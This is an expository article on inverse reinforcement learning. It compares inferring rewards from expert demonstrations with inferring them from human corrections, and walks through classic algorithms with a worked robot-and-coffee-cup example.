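# Inferring rewards from expert demonstrations and from human corrections of the learner's own behaviour

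## Watching an expert and being corrected: the two settings

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves, and the term also covers the methods that address this problem. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a numerical reward and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the inverse problem as taking behaviour as input and producing a reward.

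The motive for inferring rewards is mostly practical, since people can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well involves. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive competently but felt unable to state how much weight each factor should get.

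The learner, the system that infers the reward, can get its evidence in two ways. It can watch an expert, usually a human, do the task, or it can attempt the task itself while a human watches and corrects what it got wrong. Both produce a record of behaviour that a human preferred to something else, but they support different conclusions about the reward, and the corrections depend on what the learner did.

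### States, actions and rewards

Most work on the problem describes the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. For a robot arm carrying a cup across a desk, the state is the position of the cup, and an action is a move of the arm. Because a motor may slip, the same action can lead to different states, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The model also includes a starting state, or a probability for each possible one.

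The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. In some papers it depends on the state alone. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following it once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1$ and so on. The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is its return, and the value of a policy is the return it earns on average:

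$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Reinforcement learning looks for an optimal policy when the reward is available. The inverse problem starts from the same model without the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that this omission is what makes the problem "inverse".

### Where the inverse problem came from

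Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the task as determining an agent's reward function from its behaviour over time and a model of its environment. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one use Russell had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

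Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell proposed procedures for answering the question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They gave two reasons for wanting the reward: to model how humans and animals learn, and to build an artificial agent that acts well in a particular domain. They also distinguished two kinds of data. In the first, the learner knows the expert's policy, meaning what the expert would do in every state. In the second, which they considered more realistic, the learner has only a finite set of observed trajectories. A difficulty in both cases is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

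Economists independently arrived at much the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, when they tried to infer people's preferences from the choices they make over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that standard models in the two fields yield the same formula for the probability of each choice. But an economist may want to predict what car buyers would do under a tax rate Denmark has never tried, while a roboticist wants to train a machine.

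Copying the observed behaviour serves neither purpose well. Abbeel and Ng regard the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On transferability, Arora and Doshi explain that a small change in the environment, such as in how often actions fail, can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward as valid as before. Learning the reward can also work at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

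In Arora and Doshi's formal statement of the problem, the learner receives a Markov decision process without its reward, together with the expert's policy or a set of the expert's trajectories, and must find the reward that best explains them. The meaning of "best explains" depends on what is assumed about the expert. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sets out the most basic formulation, in which the expert behaves optimally and the learner seeks a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng make the weaker assumption that the expert tries to optimise a reward but may not succeed.

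### Three routes for a cup

Robots carrying drinks near computers are a recurring example in this literature. *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023) describes an arm moving a coffee cup across a table, with "avoid the laptop" as one of its possible goals. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a task in which the robot must hold a cup upright and avoid passing it over electronics. A simplified version of that task is enough to compare the two settings.

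Suppose the robot can carry the cup by one of three routes: S, the short way straight over the laptop; E, which passes over the laptop's edge; and L, the long way round. Every step reduces the reward by 1, and every step over the laptop reduces it by a further $w$. The human has a value of $w$ in mind that the learner does not know.

| Route | Steps | Steps over the laptop | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
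| S | 4 | 2 | $-4 - 2w$ |
| E | 5 | 1 | $-5 - w$ |
| L | 8 | 0 | $-8$ |

Moves never fail here, and there is no discounting. With discounting, it would also matter whether the laptop steps come early or late on a route.

The best route depends on $w$. S beats E when $-4 - 2w > -5 - w$, which simplifies to $w < 1$. E beats L when $-5 - w > -8$, or $w < 3$. So S is best for $w$ below 1, E for $w$ between 1 and 3, and L for $w$ above 3, with ties at exactly 1 and 3. The order of S and L also changes at $w = 2$, but this doesn't affect the best choice because E scores $-7$ there and the other two score $-8$.

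The example is simpler than real problems because it fixes the cost of a step at 1, leaving $w$ as the only unknown. If the learner also had to infer the step cost, it could set both costs to zero, which would make every route optimal, so any behaviour would fit.

### Counting visits

A single number such as "steps over the laptop" summarises a trajectory well when routes are few and moves are certain. The general tool is a count of how often a policy visits each part of the environment. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define the state-action occupancy of a policy $\pi$ as the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

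$$x(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy, $\sum_a x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy of some policy. An agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere, and this gives one equation for each state. Write $\rho_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s', a')$ for the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$. Then

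$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a'), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

These are the flow equations. We can derive them by separating a possible visit to $s$ at the start from all later visits. The first part contributes $\rho_0(s)$. Each later visit follows a visit to some pair $(s',a')$ one step before, and carries one more factor of $\gamma$ than that visit. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, presents the result as a balance between the mass at a state and the mass that enters it from outside or from the states before it.

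Summing the flow equations over all states shows that the occupancies of any policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Many authors multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that the total is 1 and the occupancy becomes a probability distribution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this normalised form and builds on the set of all valid occupancies. Because the constraints are linear, that set is a polytope, a region with flat sides. For a trip that ends, one can set $\gamma = 1$ and count visits, as in the cup example.

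Occupancy is useful because it makes the value of a policy linear in the reward. The reward at time $t$ equals $R(s,a)$ for whichever pair the agent is at, so it can be written as a sum over all pairs in which only one term is not zero. Exchanging the order of the sums then gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

This is an inner product, the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it. We can check it with a driving simulator that Syed and colleagues built. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the occupancies add up to 10. Their speed reward is 1 at top speed, so a car that always drives at top speed earns 10. Their collision reward is ½ whenever the car touches nothing, so a car that never collides earns 5.

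Often the reward depends only on a few features of the state, such as speed or closeness to other cars. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the learner can compress the occupancy further into feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature. Abbeel and Ng show that a policy's value is then the sum of its feature counts, with the same weights. In the cup example the features are steps and laptop steps, and the counts are (4, 2) for S, (5, 1) for E and (8, 0) for L. In practice the learner estimates the expert's counts by averaging over the trajectories it has seen, so the estimate is rough when there are few trajectories.

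The occupancy also contains the policy. If a policy takes action $a$ with the same probability on every visit to $s$, then $x(s,a)$ is that probability times the total visits to $s$, and division recovers it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

Syed and colleagues prove that any $x$ satisfying the flow equations is the occupancy of the policy this formula produces and, conversely, that the occupancy of any such policy satisfies the equations. In the main step of the proof, they fix a policy and show that it has only one possible occupancy, because the linear system has a single solution when $\gamma$ is below 1.

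The formula works only at states the policy visits, since elsewhere it divides zero by zero. If a robot takes S on half its trips and E on the other half, its occupancy is ½ for each of the two first moves, ½ at every later state on either route, and zero along L. From these numbers the learner can recover the even split at the start, but not what the robot would do if someone set the cup down halfway along L.

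State occupancy contains less information than state-action occupancy. If two actions in a state lead to the same place, state occupancy doesn't show which one the expert prefers. It is still enough to compute value when the reward depends only on the state, which is why Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use it in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They normalise it and start counting after the first transition, so their numbers differ slightly from those given by the definition above.

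### Who acts and who responds

In the demonstration setting, the expert carries out the task by following their own policy, while the learner records the states and, where it can observe them, the actions. From one or more trajectories, the learner estimates the expert's occupancy or feature counts and looks for a reward that would explain them. It may then use that reward to train its own policy. The expert does not have to react to the learner or even know it exists. The Google Maps demonstrations, for example, came from people travelling for their own purposes.

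Some algorithms for learning from expert demonstrations have the learner try out policies. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the learner repeatedly guesses a reward, computes the best policy for it, and compares that policy's feature counts with the expert's. These trials are part of the computation and don't change the expert's trajectories.

In the correction setting the learner acts first. Amin and colleagues give a version that lends itself to mathematical analysis:

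1. A task arrives. The learner knows how its environment works and part of its reward, but not the part that reflects the human's own preferences.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The human compares the policy's value with the best value attainable, both under the human's reward.
4. If the shortfall is below a set tolerance, the human does nothing. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the human reveals the state occupancy of an optimal policy.
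5. The learner revises what it believes about the reward, and the next task arrives.

The learner finds out whether its shortfall exceeded the tolerance but not by how much.

In robotics, the corrections can be physical. In Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a robot carries a coffee mug down to a table with a person sitting nearby. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current estimate of the person's reward and starts to follow it. If the person dislikes the motion, because the mug is tilting or is too high above the table, they push the arm. The robot infers from the push the whole trajectory the person intended, updates its estimate, and replans the rest of the movement. Earlier robots of this kind used the correction only on the next attempt. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) starts from the same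 situation, in which the robot optimises a wrong reward and the person responds to the resulting trajectory.

These two versions use the same protocol but make different assumptions about the human's reply. In the first, the reply is the best possible behaviour. In the second, Losey and colleagues assume that the person's intended trajectory earns more reward than the robot's own, and that the person roughly maximises reward while staying close to what the robot had planned. Such a reply can earn much less than the best trajectory overall.

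A person may touch the robot in either setting, so physical contact does not distinguish them. Roboticists routinely record demonstrations by guiding a passive arm through an entire task. The arm has no plan for the person to correct, so the recording does not depend on the learner's current estimate of the reward.

A human's corrections depend heavily on what the learner does. For example, a human for whom $w = 2$ always shows E as an expert. As a corrector, the same person moves the learner to E if it takes S or L, though from opposite sides. If the learner already takes E, they have nothing to correct. The same preference therefore produces three different records, depending on the learner's policy. The evidence also changes during learning, because an improved learner no longer makes the errors that used to prompt corrections. Amin and colleagues remark that having the agent "also acting"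 creates many subtleties that traditional inverse reinforcement learning does not have.

### What route E implies in each setting

Suppose an expert demonstrates E and the learner assumes E is optimal. Then E must do at least as well as every alternative. Comparing E with S gives $w \ge 1$, and comparing it with L gives $w \le 3$. In terms of occupancy, each alternative policy gives one linear inequality on the reward. A single optimal demonstration implies all of these inequalities, including those for routes that nobody took.

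Now suppose the learner takes S and the human moves it to E. If the learner infers only that E is better than S, it gets a single inequality. E has one more step than S and one fewer laptop step, so the change is worth $w - 1$, which is positive exactly when $w$ exceeds 1. This puts no upper bound on $w$. A human with $w = 10$ could make the same correction, since E earns $-15$ and S earns $-24$, even though L would be much better for them at $-8$. Perhaps they only nudged the arm away from the worst of the danger.

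The learner can get the missing bound from corrections only if it errs in the other direction. If it takes L and the human moves it to E, the new path is three steps shorter but has one more step over the laptop. This changes the reward by $3 - w$, so $w$ must be below 3. Together, the two corrections leave the same range for $w$ as the one demonstration, apart from the endpoints. But the learner receives the second correction only if its guess at $w$ is at some point high enough to make it take the long way round.

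The two results differ partly because of who acted first and partly because of how the learner interprets the human's reply. Under the protocol of Amin and colleagues, a human who answers S with E is presenting E as the best route, so that one correction also confines $w$ to between 1 and 3. If an expert shows E only as a decent route, without claiming it is the best, the learner cannot infer this range.

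## Inferring a reward from an expert's occupancy

If an optimal expert demonstrates route E, the learner knows that $w$ lies between 1 and 3, but not where in that range. Larger problems leave many more rewards open, always including the reward that is zero everywhere. A learner that wants a single reward, or a policy based on one, therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Most methods apply such a rule within the same general procedure:

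1. Choose the features on which the reward may depend.
2. Estimate the expert's feature counts by averaging over the demonstrations.
3. Use a selection rule to pick a reward.
4. Solve for the best policy under that reward.
5. Compute that policy's feature counts and compare them with the expert's.
6. If the gap is too large, pick a new reward and repeat from step 4.

The method depends on the choice of features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features almost capture the true reward, the extra loss is small, at most proportional to the largest error at any state. If the features miss something important, the learner can match every count and still behave badly. For example, a robot that counts only steps and laptop steps has no incentive to keep the cup level, even if the expert always does.

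### Ng and Russell's linear program

The rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the case where the learner knows the expert's action in every state. Let $a_1$ denote the expert's action in each state, $R$ the vector of rewards with one entry per state, and $P_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. Each row of the inverse matrix lists the expert's expected discounted visits to every state from one starting state. The rule therefore already uses occupancy, though Ng and Russell do not present it that way.

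Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for optimality in a few lines. The expert is optimal exactly when no single departure from $a_1$ leads to more valuable next states, or $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \qquad \text{for every } a \ne a_1$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$, but $R = 0$ satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell exclude it by adding two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains as heuristics for a reward that fits the expert well. The reward should make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and it should be small and simple. Together they give the program

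$$\max_R \ \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \big[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\big]_s \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each $R(s)$. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the first sum as the total margin between the expert's action and the second-best one. Without the cap, the learner could enlarge the margin forever by multiplying the reward. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most entries of $R$ to zero.

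In the cup example, the only decision is at the start. The margin of E over its nearest rival is the smaller of $w - 1$ and $3 - w$, which is largest at $w = 2$. If we subtract a penalty of $\lambda w$ from the margin, the best $w$ stays at 2 while $\lambda$ is below 1, but drops to 1, where S and E tie, once $\lambda$ is above 1. The midpoint is a reasonable guess, but choosing it reflects a preference for wide margins rather than evidence about the expert.

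When the learner has only sampled trajectories, it cannot write down these inequalities, so Ng and Russell compare the expert's estimated value with the values of a growing list of candidate policies, solving a new linear program each time the list grows. Linear programs are easy to solve, and any local optimum is also a global one. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) returned to the formulation for that reason in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. They argue that most later methods pose nonconvex problems, which is a drawback when results must be robust and reproducible. They rewrote the program so that a standard modelling package can solve it.

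### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng gave up the aim of finding the right reward and looked for a policy that does about as well as the expert. They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights $\theta$ whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the feature counts of policy $\pi$ and $\mu_E$ for the expert's. If the two lists of counts are within distance $\epsilon$ of each other, then

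$$|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |\theta \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|\theta\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The equality holds because value is linear in the counts. The next step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The last step holds because the length of $\theta$ is at most the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1. The argument works for any permitted $\theta$, so the learner is within $\epsilon$ of the expert under every permitted reward and doesn't need to find out which one the expert has.

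To find such a policy, the learner starts with an arbitrary one and keeps a list of the policies it has tried. In the maximum-margin version, it finds the weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin $t$. If $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats the process. Finding the weights is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest gap. Here one group is the single point $\mu_E$ and the other is the counts of the listed policies.

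The projection version avoids that optimisation. The learner tracks one point $\bar\mu$, a mixture of the counts found so far, and uses the difference $\mu_E - \bar\mu$ as its weights. After each new policy, it moves $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line between the old $\bar\mu$ and the new counts.

The cup example takes two rounds if we ignore the scaling of features. The expert takes E, with counts (5, 1), and the learner starts with S, at (4, 2). The difference, (1, −1), gives the first weights, which reward steps and penalise laptop steps. L is best under those weights, with a score of 8 against 4 for E. Projecting (5, 1) onto the line from S to L gives (5.2, 1.4), the counts of a robot that takes S on 70% of trips and L on 30%. The new difference is (−0.2, −0.4). These weights penalise both features, and the extra penalty for crossing the laptop is twice the penalty for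 a step, which corresponds to $w = 2$. E is the best route under these weights, and its counts match the expert's exactly, so the search ends.

In general the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

At that point the list contains at least one policy within $\epsilon$ of the expert under the true reward, but the learner cannot tell which. A person can inspect the candidates and choose one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it throughout. Syed and colleagues later showed how to turn any such mixture into an ordinary policy with the same value, by averaging the occupancies of its members and then dividing to get the action probabilities.

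### How many demonstrations are enough

The argument so far takes $\mu_E$ as given, but the learner has only an average over $m$ trajectories. Abbeel and Ng split the permitted error in two, half for the search and half for estimation. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean. Applying it to each feature and adding up the chances of failure shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's policy is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value if

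$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Because no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the quantity $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ is the error as a share of the largest possible return. For 2 features, a scaled error of 0.1 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, the formula gives $400 \times \log 80$, or about 1,753 trajectories. Halving the error quadruples this number. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.005 only raises it to about 2,674, since $\delta$ appears inside the logarithm.

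Their experiments needed much less data than the bound requires. They built grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of attempts failed and moved it in a random direction. With exact counts for an optimal expert, the projection version converged slightly faster than the maximum-margin version. With estimated counts, the learner approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories. Under the bound, 64 features would require roughly 100,000 trajectories at the same error and failure probability as before.

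Three simpler learners did worse. One copied the expert in states it had seen and moved at random elsewhere, and it needed far more trajectories. The other two assigned each region a single action or a fixed mix of actions, and these policies were too crude to ever reach the expert's level. The reward was easier to learn than the behaviour here because 64 numbers describe it, while the policy covers 16,384 cells.

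### Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program

Abbeel and Ng's learner aims to equal the expert, so a poor expert produces a poor learner. Syed and colleagues add one piece of knowledge: which direction of each feature is good. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of $k$ known basis rewards $R_i$, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. If the learner beats the expert by at least $B$ on every basis reward, it also beats the expert by at least $B$ on any weighted average. They therefore search over occupancies $x$ directly:

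$$\max_{B,\,x} \ B \quad \text{such that} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\, x(s,a) - V_i(\pi_E) \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $V_i(\pi_E)$ is the expert's value under $R_i$, and $x$ satisfies the flow equations. The learner solves the program once, without a loop, and gets an occupancy, and hence a policy, but no explicit reward. The expert's own occupancy is always a valid choice of $x$ with $B = 0$, so the learner is never worse than the expert, apart from estimation error.

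Suppose the person with the cup alternates between S and L, for average counts of (6, 1). Fewer steps and fewer laptop steps are both better. The program's solution is to take E on three trips out of four and L on the fourth. This gives counts of (5.75, 0.75), which are lower by 0.25 on both features and therefore better whatever the features' true weights. If the person instead takes E every time, no policy improves on both features, and the learner also takes E.

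The program's main advantage is speed. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 regions, it took about 11 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest variant of an earlier method by Syed and Schapire took 1,128 seconds. The earlier method is set up as a game in which the weights shift towards whichever basis rewards the learner is doing badly on, and the learner responds with the best policy for the new weights.

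The game works better with poor experts, however. Syed and colleagues designed three drivers, each perfect on one basis reward and mediocre on the other two, and drew the true weights at random. The fast driver earned 8.25 on average, while the linear program earned 8.84 and the game 9.83 when learning from that driver. The ordering was the same for the other two drivers. Both methods have the same proven guarantee, so the theory does not explain the gap. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies are better than the expert's, the linear program does not choose well among them.

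### Maximum entropy

Matching feature counts leaves a choice among policies as well as among rewards, because many mixtures of routes have the same average counts. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the distribution over paths that matches the counts and has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as possible. The learner then assumes no preference between paths beyond what the counts require.

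Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature counts of path $\zeta$. Maximising $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$, with one multiplier $\theta_i$ for each count the learner must match, gives

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. This turns the problem into ordinary statistics: choose the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. With $\tilde f$ for the average demonstrated counts, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

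$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_s D_s f_s$$

Here $D_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the current model, and $f_s$ is the feature list of that state. The gradient is the difference between the expert's feature counts and the learner's, so it is zero when they match. If moves never fail, $L$ has a single peak, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

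Listing every path is impossible in a large network, so the learner computes $D_s$ in two sweeps. It first works backwards from the end, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each state. The ratios of these sums give the action probabilities. It then works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to spread probability through the network, and adds up the expected visits to each state.

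For the cup, we keep the penalty for each step at 1, as before, and fit only $w$. The slope of the log-likelihood is then the model's expected number of laptop steps minus the demonstrated number. Suppose the demonstrations average one laptop step.

| $w$ | $P(S)$ | $P(E)$ | $P(L)$ | Expected laptop steps | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0 |
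| 4 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.29 | −0.71 |

S has two laptop steps and L has none, so an average of one requires them to be equally likely. They must therefore have equal rewards, so $-4 - 2w = -8$ and $w$ is exactly 2.

An expert who always takes E and one who alternates between S and L both average one laptop step, so the learner fits $w = 2$ to both and predicts E on 58% of trips, which is wrong for both. It matched only the feature whose weight it was fitting, and the experts differ in steps, averaging 5 and 6 respectively. Fitting the step cost as well would separate them, but no finite weights make E certain, so for the expert who always takes E, the fitted weights grow without limit while their ratio stays between 1 and 3. Stopping this growth requires some penalty on large weights, and the optimiser that Ziebart and colleagues used acts as one.

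Random transitions complicate the model, because a path the agent took by chance can look like one it preferred. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later methods mostly use causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

The maximum-entropy learner modelled the route choices of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Its reward used 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, its most likely route overlapped the driver's actual route by 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. A method that assigned probabilities to actions at each junction instead of to whole paths achieved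 77.7%, but it has a known bias. If three paths are equally good but two of them share a first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the other path 50%, whereas maximum entropy gives each path a third.

### Faster rates for maximum entropy

Until recently, the proven guarantees for methods of this kind improved only with the square root of the number of demonstrations $n$, so a tenfold improvement required a hundred times the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a rate of $1/n$ for two quantities. The first is how much further the learner's trajectories diverge from the expert's than they would under the best reward in the class. The second is the squared error in the reward weights, with errors weighted more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more. The proof covers entropy-based methods with rewards linear in bounded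 features, and it holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert exactly. It requires that different weights produce different behaviour and that $n$ be large enough. They also show that, with deterministic moves and a correct model, no estimator can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

The squared error falls as $1/n$, so the error in the weights still falls as $1/\sqrt n$. If the cup's owner chooses routes at random according to the middle row of the table, the typical error in $w$ is, to leading order, about $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.15 after 100 demonstrations and 0.015 after 10,000. Because the result concerns error in the weights, it does not directly replace Abbeel and Ng's figure of 1,753, which concerns the shortfall in return.

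It also does not show that inferring a reward always beats copying the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning, achieves the same rate when the policy has a simple form. They favour inverse reinforcement learning when a few reward weights explain behaviour that would be hard to write down as a policy.

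### Adversarial matching, with and without actions

All the methods above depend on a hand-picked list of features. Those with an inner loop also have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they change the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, addressed both problems by asking what policy comes out at the end if the learner may use any cost function at all, a cost being a reward with its sign reversed. Let $\psi(c)$ be a penalty on the cost function $c$ and $H(\pi)$ the causal entropy. They proved that inferring a cost and then solving for a policy gives the same result as

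$$\min_\pi \ \max_c \ \Big[\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\big(x_\pi(s,a) - x_E(s,a)\big) - \psi(c)\Big] - H(\pi)$$

where $x_\pi$ and $x_E$ are the occupancies of the learner and the expert. Without a penalty, any difference between the occupancies lets the cost grow forever, so the learner has to match the expert exactly. The costs are the multipliers on those matching constraints, just as $\theta$ was in the maximum-entropy model. If the penalty permits only weighted sums of features, the formula turns into the count-matching objectives of Abbeel and Ng or of Syed and colleagues, plus an entropy term.

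Exact matching is useless with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the inner problem into classification. A neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Training alternates between this step and changing the policy slightly so that its pairs look more like the expert's. At the optimum, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

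They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid learning to walk, it reached the expert's level with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of that level. Cloning did better than the method on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. The count-matching methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot, which suggests that their features were a poor fit. However, the learner needed about as many steps in the simulator as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

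Once the learner's occupancy matches the expert's, the discriminator can do no better than output ½ everywhere, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The discriminator is therefore not a reward in the usual sense. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify the method as inverse reinforcement learning.

Matching state-action pairs also requires a record of the expert's actions, which a video of a person does not provide. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) matches pairs of consecutive states instead, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) uses a discriminator that takes only states as input. *f-IRL* (2020) also matches state occupancies, but it produces a reward function of the state, which it adjusts to reduce the divergence between the expert's occupancy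 and the learner's. Ho and Ermon's objective remains a common reference point. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses it as background for a study of imitation among several agents, and the rates Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved apply to the same min-max formulation when the reward is linear.

### Demonstrations that misstate the expert's occupancy

Matching occupancies makes sense only if the demonstrations show how often the expert visits each state. A teacher may instead concentrate on the difficult parts of a task, or supply separate examples of what to do in particular situations. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which such demonstrations lead both Syed and colleagues' program and Ho and Ermon's method to the wrong policy, even though the learner has seen the right action in every state.

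In their example, action $a_1$ in the first state usually leaves the agent there, action $a_2$ moves it to the second state, and the second state offers only one action. The expert always takes $a_1$. The data contain one example from each state, so the learner estimates that the expert divides its time equally between them. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent starts in the first state, and $a_1$ fails to keep it there 1% of the time. The expert then makes about 9.2 of its 10 discounted visits to the first state, but the learner estimates 5. The linear program's closest match takes $a_2$ on one in twelve visits to the first state, though no demonstration includes that action. If each visit to the first state earns a reward of 1 and the second state earns nothing, the learner earns about 5.5 and the expert 9.2. More data would not help if it were still split equally between the two states.

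Doko and colleagues propose using the demonstrated actions and ignoring how often each state appears. Their learner treats every policy that agrees with the expert in the demonstrated states as a possible expert. It then picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where a policy's worst-case regret is the most that any possible expert could outperform it by under any permitted reward. With suitable limits on the reward weights, this too is a linear program. If the demonstrations cover every state, the expert's policy is the only one left, and the learner recovers it exactly.

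The remedy can miss what the expert's state frequencies reveal about its choices. Suppose one action in the starting state leads to a good state and another to a bad one, and the demonstrations come only from the good state. An occupancy matcher would infer that the expert goes to the good state. The robust learner has no evidence about the starting state, so it picks each action with equal probability. Doko and colleagues therefore add an optional constraint that keeps the learner's feature counts close to the estimated ones, for cases where the frequencies are trustworthy.

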